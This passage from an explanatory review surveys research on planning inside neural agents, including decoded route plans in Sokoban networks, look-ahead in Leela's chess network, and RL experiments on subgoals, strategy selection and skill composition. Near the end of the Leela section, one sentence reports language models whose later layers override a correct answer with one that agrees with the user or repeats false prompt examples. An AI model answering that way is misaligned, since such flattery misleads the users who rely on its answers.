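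To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no pause when corridors were 2 squares long, and pauses of one, two and three steps when they were 6, 10 and 14 squares long. The board doesn't change during a pause, so pausing only gives the agent more time to compute. A search that works back from the far end of the corridor would produce this pattern. The pattern would be hard to explain if the agent recognised dangerous corridors at a glance.

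The arrows also became more accurate during pauses, on average over 1,000 ordinary levels. However, the researchers measured accuracy against what the agent later did, so the score would rise if the agent were settling on a route, whether or not the route was getting better.

### Rewriting the plan

To test whether the arrows control the agent, Bush and colleagues wrote new ones into the network. For each value $k$ of a concept, a probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for the 32 numbers $g$. The researchers added the weights themselves to the network's activity at the chosen square:

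$$g' = g + w_k.$$

Adding $w_k$ to $g$ raises the probe's score for $k$ from $w_k \cdot g$ to $w_k \cdot g + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$. By the probe's measure, the square is now more like one with the value $k$. If the agent uses the same information as the probe, it should act more as if the square had that value.

They built two kinds of level, each with a short route that the agent normally takes and a longer one that also works. The routes are either paths for the agent to reach the part of the board with the boxes or paths for pushing a box. The edit marked the squares of the short route "never" at every step. It also placed one arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had moved onto that square or pushed the box off it.

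An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, so confusing the agent was not enough. The table gives the success rates on 200 levels of each kind, averaged over five sets of vectors. For comparison, the researchers also added random vectors of similar length.

| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box route: probe vectors | Box route: random vectors |
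|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in some cases, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points for the agent's path in layer 3, compared with almost zero for the probe vectors. The 200 levels of each kind come from only 25 designs, each reflected and rotated to make eight versions. Still, the gap between the probe and random vectors in layer 3 is far too large to be explained by general disruption.

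Bush and colleagues don't directly explain why the box edits worked less well in layers 1 and 2, but some of their other experiments suggest that the layers do different jobs. In a nine-layer agent, edits to box routes worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although probes read the routes slightly better from layer 8. The researchers suspect that several layers carry the route but only one revises it. In the three-layer agent too, the layer where probes read box routes best (layer 2) was not the layer where edits worked best (layer 3). If this agent revises its box routes mainly in layer 3, it could undo an edit made in an earlier layer.

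All these edits made the agent play worse than usual, so the researchers also tested whether an edit could make it play better. They took 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without extra thinking time, and edited the network to mark the mouth of the corridor as a square the agent would step onto. At suitable layers and strengths, the edit led the agent to leave the corridor open and solve levels it would otherwise have lost, much as extra thinking time did. An arbitrary change to a network can easily damage its play but is much less likely to improve it, so this is some of the best evidence that the arrows work as a plan.

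A successful edit shows that some activity can control behaviour, but other activity may normally share that control. When Bush and colleagues made the vectors too strong, fewer edits succeeded, which they attributed to the vectors producing activity unlike the network's own. Geiger and colleagues reduce this problem by swapping in activity from another real run. A failed edit is even less informative, since another layer may have restored the original plan.

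### Path channels

Editing a plan can show that it affects the agent's behavior, but not how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the method by examining the weights of another DRC network that also learned Sokoban by reinforcement learning alone. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers per square, so its memory is in effect 96 maps of the board, called channels. The researchers inspected every channel by hand and found that 59 hold routes. In one of these *path channels*, for example, a high number on a square means a box there will move right.

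To check that the plan is stored in the path channels, they erased what chosen channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger effect isn't just due to erasing more channels.

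The network builds its routes with *kernels*, small sets of weights that update each square from the squares around it. When the level begins, some kernels activate path channels next to boxes and targets. Others then extend each route by a square or so at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Kernels that extend a route straight ahead are stronger than those that turn a corner, so a route tends to go straight until something stops it.

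Walls produce negative numbers, and the same kernels pass these back along the route. In one large level, the route growing back from the target passed a possible turning, turned a corner further on, and hit a wall. The negative numbers then spread back along this dead end and weakened that part of the route. A new route grew from the earlier turning and joined the one coming from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and extended it through the wall.

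If two good routes remain, the channel for one direction at each square suppresses the channels for the others, so the slightly stronger route soon suppresses the other. After the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The network also has separate channels for moves it will need much later. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the later move until the first box has gone through.

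This account allows predictions that a list of probe scores would not. The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer wall, and its routes fade on much larger ones. Taufeeque and colleagues reasoned that stronger extension kernels would prevent long routes from fading. They multiplied the kernels' weights by 1.4, and the network solved a 40-by-40 level.

Reading the channels directly also gave better control than using probes. When the researchers tried to make the agent take a different next action, editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for probe vectors. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely tend to be active at the same time as the plan. (The agent's own channels matter only while it isn't pushing a box, which lowers both figures for its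 movements.)

The description is incomplete because the researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, although they did find the main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starts. Even so, the description meets the three conditions better than the decoded arrows alone, because the negative numbers give the network a specific way to reject a route. The plan-making procedure can also be put into a sentence: the network extends routes from the boxes and the targets until they meet, and retreats from dead ends.

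### Hierarchical or only long-range?

A plan can reach far into the future without being hierarchical. A route of thirty arrows is long, but each arrow applies to only one square. A hierarchical plan would also need a higher-level choice, such as "put this box on that target".

The network seems to plan at two levels, one for the boxes and one for the agent's own movement. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, it first computes routes for the boxes, then copies them into the channels for the agent's movement, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand to push. It separately finds a path from the agent to the box. Bush and colleagues found fewer mistakes in the arrows for boxes than in those for the agent, where most mistakes were in the steps between pushes. In a more ordinary network they also studied, with 24 blocks and no memory, plans for the boxes were easiest to read at about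 block 10 and plans for the agent's movement at about block 16.

So the agent takes its steps in order to move boxes along their routes, and each box route lasts for many steps. Pushing a box to its target is a reasonable candidate for what Sutton and colleagues call an option, and its end condition is easy to state. But the network plans both the agent's steps and the boxes' routes square by square. Neither study found a variable that represents the choice of target and that the network uses to work out the route. The network may never make that choice separately, and a box may end up at whichever target its route reaches first.

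The edits are ambiguous evidence of hierarchy. Placing one arrow at the start of the long route and "never" marks on the short one was enough to change many later moves. That looks like one high-level choice controlling many low-level ones, but the extension kernels would also produce these changes by growing a new route from the arrow, square by square. When two boxes had routes to the same target, the agent often sent one of the boxes elsewhere. It may keep a record of which box belongs to which target, or the routes may only compete with each other.

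A more direct test would use a level in which a box could go to either of two targets. Researchers would look for activity that differs only with the choice of target, swap it between two runs, and see whether the entire route changed. Without such a result, the safest description is long-range planning in which box movements come before the agent's own. The subgoal controllers of Kobayashi and colleagues, by contrast, act on larger units of behaviour.

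### Look-ahead in Leela

Sokoban has simple rules and no opponent. The first evidence of this kind in a much harder game came from the chess program Leela. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's network with the tree search turned off, so any looking ahead had to happen inside the network. Even without search, the network has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

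Leela's network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The researchers took chess puzzles with a single winning move and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version didn't. In one example, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must take it, and then gives checkmate with a rook. The knight move is good only because of the rook move, which is the third move counting both players' turns.

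If the network looks ahead, it should have information about the third move while it is choosing the first. The researchers made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example with one piece removed, in which Leela preferred a different move but the weaker network's choice hardly changed. They then replaced Leela's activity in the original position with its activity in the altered one, one square at a time. Since the new activity came from a real position, this edit is closer to a swap than to the added vectors used in Sokoban.

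In layer 10, changing the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Changing the most influential other square, excluding the one where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

The researchers also found an attention head, one of 360 components that pass information between squares, that carries information from the third move's square back to the first's. They set to zero the single number in it that links these two squares, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. A simple probe could identify the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

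Jenner and colleagues acknowledge limits to this evidence. They chose difficult puzzles that Leela gets right, so the results provide little information about ordinary positions. The selection also favoured sacrifices, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. They followed only one line of play, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares several.

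Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined how far ahead Leela looks and whether it compares alternative lines. Traces of the future line extend to the seventh move (the player's own fourth), though probes could read that move only poorly. Cruz then used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which Leela gave similar probabilities. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. We would expect this if the network were weighing the two lines, and it is closer to evidence of evaluation than anything in the earlier study.

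But the mechanism also depends heavily on the type of position. The attention head that carries information back matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed and when the line ends in checkmate. Another head matters more in longer lines without checkmate. Cruz couldn't determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and it may be something in between. The same patterns apply to moves one to three, three to five and five to seven, so the network has learned more than a set of separate tricks. But a general search wouldn't depend so much on whether moves land on the same square.

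### When other preferences override the plan

Leela has a working look-ahead mechanism, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, by Elias Sandmann and colleagues, shows that the network often doesn't follow it. They treated each layer as though it were the last and read off the move it would choose. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, some middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output was a different move. They call these *forgotten puzzles*. The network solved 23,601 other puzzles that met similar criteria.

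The look-ahead mechanism worked in the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on them, the square of the third move was again unusually important, and the same attention head carried information back from it. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. The network's estimate of who is winning also favoured the correct move in 97% of cases.

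About 87% of the winning lines involve a sacrifice, and 77% start with a check. In 68% of forgotten puzzles, the network played a quiet move instead. The researchers found that its later layers put more weight on safety, such as reducing the opponent's threats, and suspected that this preference was overriding the look-ahead. To test this, they changed the activity in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and its success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

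The edit did more than remove an obstacle, because the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so a more aggressive network will do better on them for more than one reason. The edited network also failed 129 puzzles that it used to solve. The experiment is strong evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but it does not show exactly how that preference overrides the look-ahead.

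Leela's network is trained to match the choices of a tree search. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93% of the weight on average, so the training objective does not explain the network's mistakes. Caution is probably a good habit in most of the positions the network trained on, and it carries over to the rare ones where it is wrong. A correct description of an agent's internal plan can therefore still lead to a wrong prediction of its move, unless the description also includes the habits that compete with the plan.

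### What carries over to agents that imitate first

None of these agents learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The Sokoban agents learned only by reinforcement learning. Leela's training games come from self-play, with no human examples, but Jenner and colleagues report that this particular network learned by supervised learning from an earlier Leela network's searches. It therefore learned by imitating a self-play program, with no reinforcement learning of its own afterwards.

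Either kind of training can be enough to produce a mechanism that looks ahead, as reinforcement learning was in Sokoban and imitation was in chess. A plan inside an agent like AlphaStar, which was trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, would not be very surprising. Finding out which stage produced it would require running the same probes and edits on the network before and after reinforcement learning.

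Imitating people may not have the same effect as imitating a search. Leela's network learned from the fraction of the search that went to each move, which contains much more information than the single move a human player made. Human players look ahead too, but some of their moves come from mistakes or habit, and a network can learn to predict those without planning.

The method will also be harder to apply to StarCraft. In Sokoban and chess, the researchers knew where to look because the networks keep information about each square in the part of their activity that corresponds to it. The entire board was visible, and the researchers could guess the relevant concepts from the rules. StarCraft has a hidden map and an opponent who interferes, and a plan might concern something with no fixed location, such as an economy or a threat. Failing to find arrows in AlphaStar would therefore be very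 weak evidence that it doesn't plan.

The override in Leela may matter more for agents that start by imitating humans. Such an agent has many imitated habits and is penalized for departing from them, even when a plan calls for an unusual action. Reinforcement learning might teach it to follow the plan instead of the habit when the plan wins more often, or might strengthen the habit because it usually works. Sandmann and colleagues cite related results in language models, where a middle layer contains the right answer but later layers replace it with one that repeats false examples in the prompt or agrees with the user.

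## Controlled experiments on what imitation supplies and reinforcement learning adds

If researchers found a plan inside AlphaStar, they would have trouble telling whether it came from imitation or reinforcement learning, because the training data held almost a million human games and nobody has listed the strategies in them. In controlled experiments, researchers make the imitation data themselves, so they know which subgoals or strategies it contains. They can leave some out and check whether the missing ones appear after reinforcement learning. However, this limits them to small, artificial tasks.

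### Subgoals in a model trained only to imitate

Kobayashi and colleagues, at Google, asked whether a network that learns only to predict actions also learns what the actions are for. In their grid world, an agent moves around a 7-by-7 board with four walls and eight coloured squares. It has to step on certain colours in a certain order, and stepping on a wrong colour ends the attempt. The colours come in four fixed pairs, labelled A to D here, and visiting one pair is a subgoal.

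The recordings cover 16 tasks of three subgoals each, such as A, C, B. They show what the agent saw and did, but not its task, its subgoals or any reward. None of the 16 tasks goes directly from A to B, B to C, C to D or D to A. The test task, A, B, C, D, A, B, is twice as long and consists entirely of these missing changes. In a second environment, a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant" walks between coloured squares by setting the force at each of its eight joints. Each colour is a subgoal, and the test again contains only changes of subgoal that are absent from the recordings.

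Linear probes could read the current subgoal from the imitation-trained model. In the grid world, they were right about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% in the deeper ones, compared with about 25% for guessing. The 50% figure understates how well they did, because an agent's first steps towards red may also be its first steps towards green. The probes assigned more probability to the correct subgoal as the agent moved and its goal became clearer.

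To test whether this information controls behaviour, Kobayashi and colleagues edited the residual stream halfway through the network:

$$e \leftarrow e + Ue.$$

Here $e$ is the list of 256 numbers at the current step, and $U$ is a matrix that stands for one subgoal. In the grid world, $U$ computes 16 weighted sums of the numbers in $e$ and adds 16 fixed patterns, each in proportion to one of the sums. The correction therefore depends on the agent's situation, unlike the fixed vectors that Bush and colleagues added in Sokoban. The researchers trained one matrix per subgoal on labelled recordings, without changing the model. When they activated the matrices in the order the test task required, the model completed the new sequence in a high proportion of trials.

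Most of the skill probably came from the model rather than from the trained edit. Each matrix in the grid world has only about 8,000 adjustable numbers, and the edit is linear, so it could hardly find a path around walls by itself. The edits also worked better on models that had spent longer learning to imitate.

The edits worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could still detect the subgoal in layers close to the output. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the network needs several layers to turn a subgoal into the next step. By the last layers, that step is largely settled, so an edit there has little effect on it.

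### Finding the subgoals without labels

So far the researchers had told the system what the subgoals were. They next built a second network, the *metacontroller*, to discover suitable edits from unlabelled recordings. It reads the model's activity and produces a code $z$ of eight numbers, which a decoder turns into a matrix $U$. A gate β decides at each step whether to keep the old code or adopt a newly proposed one, $\tilde z$:

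$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}.$$

The old code stays when β is 0, and the new code replaces it when β is 1. The metacontroller learns by helping the frozen model predict the recorded actions. During this training it has access to the whole recording, including future steps, because an agent's goal often becomes clear only in hindsight.

A penalty stops the metacontroller from simply passing on the future actions. The penalty grows as each proposed code departs further from random noise. While the gate is shut, the proposal has no effect, so it can be noise and incur no penalty. The useful policy with the smallest penalty is to propose an informative code when the subgoal changes and then hold it.

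The metacontroller learned to do this. Its gate stayed close to 0 or 1, although the training objective did not require this, and it opened almost exactly when the recorded agent moved on to a new subgoal. In terms of options, each code selected a behavior and the gate determined when it ended.

The codes also kept some of their meaning in new situations. Kobayashi and colleagues switched on codes that had been active when the ant reached the blue square, this time in the middle of other journeys. The ant then reached the intended square in 36% of trials, compared with 23% without the code. In another test, they tried to make the ant go straight from one colour to a second, a combination missing from the recordings, and success rose from 10% to 24%. These codes came from random sampling, which probably made them less precise. Still, "go to blue" was a poor prediction of where the ant would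 end up, even though it correctly named the square the code pushed it towards.

The researchers then let the model's own parameters change while the metacontroller was learning. In most runs, the gate now opened once, at the start, and never again. The two networks together still predicted actions well, but the codes no longer matched the subgoals. The division into subgoals had evidently come from the earlier imitation training, and the frozen model preserved it. This is a stronger finding than a successful probe, because the metacontroller received no list of subgoals and recovered them anyway. (It did receive the gate, a piece of hierarchy that its designers built in.)

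### Reinforcement learning over internal edits

The last stage compared two ways of learning the long test task by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and 0 otherwise. Most experiments of this kind use a method named GRPO or a close relative. The model makes several attempts, and training makes the actions in attempt $i$ more or less likely according to its advantage,

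$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ and σ are the average and standard deviation across the attempts. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

Ordinary RL fine-tuning ran into this difficulty. The imitation-trained model completed the test task about once in a million attempts, so RL would initially have about one success per million episodes to learn from. The model could reproduce the journeys in its recordings, but because it chose one move at a time, it almost never tried a new order of subgoals.

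Kobayashi and colleagues call the alternative *internal RL*. A new policy picks a code $z$, the frozen model carries it out until the gate opens, and then the policy picks another. The grid-world task takes about six of these decisions instead of up to 100 moves. If each code matched one of the four subgoals perfectly, random choices would produce the right sequence once in $4^6 = 4{,}096$ attempts.

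| What reinforcement learning adjusts | Result within a million episodes |
|---|---|
| The model's own actions | Fails |
| Codes, held until the gate opens | High success rate |
| Codes, with a new one at every step | Some early successes, but no lasting improvement |
| Codes from a metacontroller trained jointly with the model | Stays near zero |
| Codes from CompILE, an earlier method for finding subgoals | Stays near zero |

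The third row separates two advantages of acting through subgoals. Random codes produced more early successes than random moves, even when the codes changed at every step. But the agent could learn from those successes only when each code lasted for a whole subgoal. Working out which decisions earned the reward is fairly easy with six decisions and much harder with a hundred.

Imitation had therefore supplied usable subgoals, but ordinary RL failed to exploit them. An agent trained in the usual way doesn't automatically choose among its own subgoals when it explores. The experiment doesn't show what successful RL does to subgoals, because ordinary RL never got enough reward to change much. AlphaStar's league, by contrast, gave it wins to learn from throughout training.

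### Choosing between known strategies

Experimenters can control which methods of solving a problem a language model has seen. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to do arithmetic modulo 11, in which 10 + 10 gives 9, the remainder when 20 is divided by 11. Each problem gave the numbers scrambled names (7 might appear as "e10"), so the model couldn't rely on sums it had memorised.

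In an *evaluation* problem, the model gets a starting number and some steps and has to find the result. One example from the paper starts with 7, adds 3, adds 10 and multiplies by 4. There are two ways to solve it.

- **Forward:** 7 + 3 = 10. Then 10 + 10 = 20, which is 9. Then 9 × 4 = 36, which is 3.
- **Backward:** Call the result $x$ and undo each step. Multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 4, because 4 × 3 = 12, which is 1. This gives $3x$, then $3x - 10$, then $3x - 13$, which is $3x + 9$ modulo 11. Setting it equal to the starting number, 7, gives $x = 3$.

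Forward reasoning is easier here. In an *inversion* problem, the model gets the result and has to find the starting number, so backward reasoning is easier. From a result of 3, undoing the steps gives 3 × 3 = 9, then 9 − 10 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11, then 10 − 3 = 7. Reasoning forward would mean carrying an unknown through every step and solving an equation at the end.

The researchers fine-tuned one version of the model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions, and one on a random mixture of the two. All the examples had two to five steps. They then trained each version by RL on problems with six to nine steps, rewarding only the final answer. The table gives accuracy on the longer problems before and after RL.

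| Strategies taught | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems | All problems after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97% → 99% | 11% → 11% | 58% |
| Backward only | 12% → 12% | 39% → 96% | 51% |
| Both | 64% → 97% | 27% → 94% | 96% |

There are 11 possible answers, so guessing is right 9% of the time. On long problems that didn't suit their strategy, the single-strategy models were barely better than guessing, and RL didn't help them. None of them developed the other strategy, although it uses the same operations in a different order.

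The model that could use both strategies started by choosing between them at random. Within about 40 RL updates, it learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion, which accounted for most of its gain. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this process *strategy selection*. A slower process, *strategy improvement*, made each strategy more reliable on long problems. For example, the backward-only model rose from 39% to 96% on inversion.

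The single-strategy models needed hard practice problems to improve. When the researchers ran RL on two-to-five-step problems instead, the backward-only model's overall accuracy on long problems fell from 24.5% to 18.4% and the forward-only model's from 57% to 48%. The mixed model's rose from 47% to 60%, because it could still learn which strategy to use.

Selection can look like a new habit. In one run, 90% of the RL problems were evaluation problems, and about 90% of the model's solutions came to use forward reasoning. The model was still matching each strategy to its problems, but someone who saw only the solutions might conclude that RL had given it a general preference for forward reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suspect that something similar explains why some language models check and correct themselves more often after RL.

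The learned matching has two levels, because the choice of strategy shapes dozens of later steps. It is also easy to put into words, and someone who knows the rule can predict how the model will tackle a new problem. But the researchers didn't look inside the network for a variable that stores the choice, and the words "Undo Step 3" at the start of a solution may be enough to keep the model working backwards.

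RL doesn't always keep several strategies. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* analyses models trained on a mix of short and rare long solutions to a single task, deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. RL after imitation allows the model to generalise, whereas imitation alone needs extreme resources to do so. According to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, RL in that setting settles on the most accurate strategy. There is no reason to keep a second strategy when there is only one kind of problem.

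### Composing known skills

A strategy could also be new in the weaker sense of combining familiar parts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with 25 functions that change a string of letters. One drops repeated neighbouring letters, and another adds the string's mirror image to its end. Applied in that order, they turn "aab" into "ab" and then "abba".

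The functions had meaningless names, such as "func_16". Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, on correct solutions to single-function problems until it could apply each function from its name alone. They then trained copies of this model in different ways and tested them on combinations of functions that hadn't appeared in this second stage of training. One copy learned by *rejection fine-tuning*, which means sampling the model's own solutions, discarding the wrong ones and training the model to imitate the rest.

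| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs also raised accuracy on chains of four functions, from about 1% to 15%. The model had not practised combining the test functions or working through chains of that length, so it must have learned something general about nesting.

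On three-function problems, the model trained by RL on pairs never ignored the nesting. Most of its errors came from applying an individual function incorrectly. Ignoring the nesting caused more than half of the other models' failures, typically because they applied one function and left out the rest.

The ability even carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the basics of both tasks, then ran RL only on the string task. Its accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

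In the earlier *OMEGA (2025)*, RL on separate mathematical skills produced strong gains on each skill, but models that had mastered two skills usually failed at problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues argue that the RL training gave them no incentive to combine skills, and their own single-function run failed in the same way. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training (2026)* also found that practice on separate skills could leave a model unable to combine them, although practice on combined tasks carried over to the separate skills.

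But practice on combinations isn't always enough. Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained their arithmetic problems, so that the answer to one part became an input to the next, and ran RL on chains of three to five parts. RL extended the skill to these longer chains when the imitation data had included two-part chains, but produced no improvement when the data had contained only separate problems, even though the model could solve the parts. The researchers say this is in tension with Yuan's result.

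Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, reached a similar conclusion with programs that transform coloured grids. Models fine-tuned on single-operation programs learned no two-operation programs from subsequent RL.

Ma and Anand also found that many apparent examples of composition don't teach it. For instance, flipping a grid horizontally and then vertically is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is a single operation in their language, so a model can learn the example without combining anything. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on examples without such shortcuts solved 18.3% of new two-operation tasks within 64 attempts, compared with 0.6% when trained on examples with them. RL after training on the shortcut-free examples added about two percentage points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more, and it brought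 no progress on programs with three or four operations.

### When the answer depends on the starting model

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that there is no general answer to whether RL creates new abilities, because the result depends on the base model, meaning the model before RL. Qu describes the base model with two measurements. *Primitive coverage* is how reliably it performs each basic operation when told which one to apply. *Full-solution support* is how often it produces a complete correct solution by itself, given a realistic number of attempts.

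When a model knows the operations and often completes solutions, RL can make its existing solutions more common. If it knows the operations but rarely completes a solution, its difficulty is in combining them. If it also lacks some of the operations, it may need more imitation training before RL can help.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. The test problems were sequences of two to four operations that included both F and G, and a solution counted only if every intermediate string was correct. The table shows the accuracy of three small models, each prepared differently, before and after the same RL training.

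| Taught before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

In the third row, all three models could perform F and G almost perfectly but had never seen them combined. Two learned nothing from RL, while Gemma reached 48%. Qu found that before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries each. Those rare successes were apparently enough to get learning started, though no such successes had appeared on the test problems.

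This largely reconciles the earlier results. Before RL on pairs, Yuan's model already solved about 5% of three-function problems, so RL had successes to reinforce. Ma and Anand's models were probably in the same position as Qu's two Qwen models. The failure with chained arithmetic is less clear. With 11 possible answers, that model would have earned some reward by luck, but lucky guesses don't teach a model how to link the parts.

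One of Qu's two measurements, whether the model ever reached a full solution, predicted the outcome well. Qu acknowledges that the other, primitive coverage, has not yet been shown to improve that prediction. In the second row of the table, the models learned G only inside mixed sequences and used it correctly there, but scored close to zero when asked to perform G alone. A model can evidently have a skill in one context that a direct test in another context fails to find, so testing an agent's concepts one at a time may miss some that it has.

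Models trained with RL learn some kinds of composition better than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each Countdown solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. What the models learned through RL carried over to tree shapes absent from training. They mastered shallow, balanced trees, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on trees that lean to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)).

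### Shortcuts that RL assembled

Llama and Qwen had learned from large bodies of text before these experiments, and nobody knows how many examples of composition that text contained. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) removed this uncertainty by training a transformer from scratch on an artificial language of 20 symbols.

The language has rules for replacing one symbol with several, and the model can also apply them in reverse to shorten a string. If *ae* shortens to *c* and *bc* shortens to *a*, then *bae* becomes *bc* and then *a*. The imitation data contained long chains of these single steps. During RL, the model had to reduce a string to one particular symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to write out every step on the harder problems.

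Before RL, the model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve problems from these groups within 16 attempts. It did so by merging steps, such as going straight from *bae* to *a*. Since Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the rules, they could check whether each merged step was valid.

Early in training, RL mostly made single steps more reliable. Valid merged steps became more common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. By the end, most of the merged steps in the model's solutions were ones it had used at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a stock of reusable shortcuts rather than finding new ones by chance each time.

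Rejection fine-tuning, on the same problems, produced many more invalid shortcuts. A comparison with failures explains much of the difference. Suppose that a certain shortcut appears in $k^+$ of the $n^+$ successful attempts at a problem and in $k^-$ of the $n^-$ failed ones. GRPO makes it more or less common roughly in line with

$$\frac{k^+}{n^+} - \frac{k^-}{n^-}.$$

If an invalid shortcut appears in two of four successes and three of four failures, the difference in frequency is −0.25, and training discourages the shortcut. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and imitates the successes in full, including the two that contain the shortcut.

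The model had to see sustained sequences of shortening steps in the imitation data before RL could compress them. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often one shortening step directly followed another in that data. When such steps were mostly isolated, RL never reliably developed merged steps, even if the total number of shortening steps was the same as in a version that worked better.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. After RL, the model used merged steps in every solution that would otherwise have been too long. One merged step replaces "X or (Y xor Y)" with "X", since "Y xor Y" is always false. Neither the demonstrations nor the RL problems had required this simplification, but the model applied it correctly in 7 of 9 test circuits. Before RL, it had used no merged steps that it hadn't been shown.

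This seems to conflict with *Select and Improve*, where no new strategy emerged. One difference is that the length limit strongly favored shortcuts for the model in the artificial language, while the arithmetic models could always write out every step. Training length may also matter, since Krishnamurthy and colleagues stopped after 500 to 1,000 updates, though the updates in the two experiments aren't directly comparable. A merged step also combines steps the model had already learned, so it is a smaller invention than reasoning backwards would have been for a forward-only model.

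Merged steps also differ from the grid world's subgoals as a kind of hierarchy. A subgoal guides many actions that the agent still has to carry out, whereas a merged step lets the model skip them. Both can be put into words, but merged steps may be the clearest case so far, because each is a short rule that a person can check and then use to predict the model's next line.

### From toy tasks to large agents

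The controlled experiments provide their strongest evidence about what is possible. Imitation alone can produce subgoals that control behaviour over many steps, and rewarding only the final answer can lead a model to build reusable shortcuts. Neither result required labelling the abstractions for the base model.

It is much harder to say how often such abstractions form outside the laboratory. In the grid world, every recorded agent pursued one subgoal at a time and finished it before starting the next, so tracking the current subgoal helps a network a great deal in predicting the agent's actions. StarCraft players attack, build and scout in the same minute, and abandon plans halfway through. A gate that holds one code at a time would describe this behaviour poorly, even if the network had well-organised goals.

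The quality of the recordings also matters. The imitation-trained model in the grid world still formed usable subgoals when the researchers mixed random moves into its data, but the metacontroller needed nearly optimal recordings to find them. AlphaStar learned from people who made many mistakes, so it might have subgoals that this method would miss. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution about their results because the setting was so controlled, and they leave larger models to future work.

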